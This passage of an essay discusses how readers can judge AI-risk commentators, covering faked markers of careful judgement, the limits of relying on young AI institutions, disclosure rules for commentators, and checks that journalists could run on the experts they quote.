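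Teaching people to recognise markers of good judgement can also teach performers which markers to fake. If teachers tell everyone that careful people give ranges instead of single figures, careless people will give ranges too. It is safer to teach questions whose answers are hard to prepare, such as what discovery would halve a commentator's P(doom). Teachers should also explain that a failed test is a reason to ignore a marker, so that students don't start to see performances everywhere.

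### Relying on institutions

Harris also suggests relying less on individuals and more on the institutions around them. A scientist may be vain and stubborn, but rivals can build their reputations by exposing her mistakes, so readers can trust a scientific consensus without admiring any particular scientist.

This works badly for AI risk, where readers have no consensus to rely on. The institutions are also young, and rivals can't always check each other's work because some of the evidence is private, as with METR's report on Anthropic. Funders and employers can bias institutions as well as commentators.

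Young institutions can still do narrower jobs well, such as running the same tests on every company's models, storing forecasts where nobody can delete them, and paying opponents to work together. An outsider can ask whether an institution has ever published a result that its funders or staff would have preferred to hide. An honest institution will eventually publish one, but an institution that exists to please its supporters would risk losing their support by doing so.

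Levy wants society to make signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. When people began to trade with strangers, they could no longer rely on personal reputation, so they developed substitutes such as trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants equivalents for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. But he warns against giving too much power to governments, companies or individuals who would be tempted to abuse it.

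That warning is particularly relevant to AI, because governments are competing to lead in the technology and companies are selling it. An official list of trustworthy AI commentators could easily end up favouring people whose views suit those governments and companies. A rule that commentators must disclose their employers and investments would be safer, because enforcing it wouldn't require anyone to decide who is right about extinction.

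### Journalists who check

Most readers meet AI experts through journalists. Time cites a 2013 study of nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television. Time also admits that journalists often can't assess what these experts tell them. A reporter in a hurry calls a familiar expert and prints a quotation, which lets her publish a claim without vouching for it. The expert gains authority from appearing in the news, and the newspaper gains authority from quoting an expert, even though nobody has checked the claim. If the reporter quotes one worried professor and one calm one, she publishes two unchecked claims instead of one.

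Reporters could make several useful checks without understanding how AI works. They could read a commentator's summary of the other side to someone on that side and ask whether it is fair. They could look up what the commentator said two years ago, ask what would change her mind, and call her again if it happens. Few readers have the time for this, and a famous researcher is more likely to answer a newspaper than a stranger.

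They could also separate technical questions from questions of value. Time, who covered the pandemic as a science journalist, points out that epidemiologists knew more than other people about slowing a virus but had no special knowledge of how to weigh freedom against illness. Likewise, an AI researcher may know how likely a model is to misbehave, but that doesn't qualify her to decide how much danger is acceptable in return for new medicines.

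Journalists have their own interests. Frightening predictions and scornful rebuttals both attract readers, and some publishers license their articles to AI companies while others are suing them. A newspaper with such a deal or lawsuit should disclose it whenever it tells readers which AI experts to believe.
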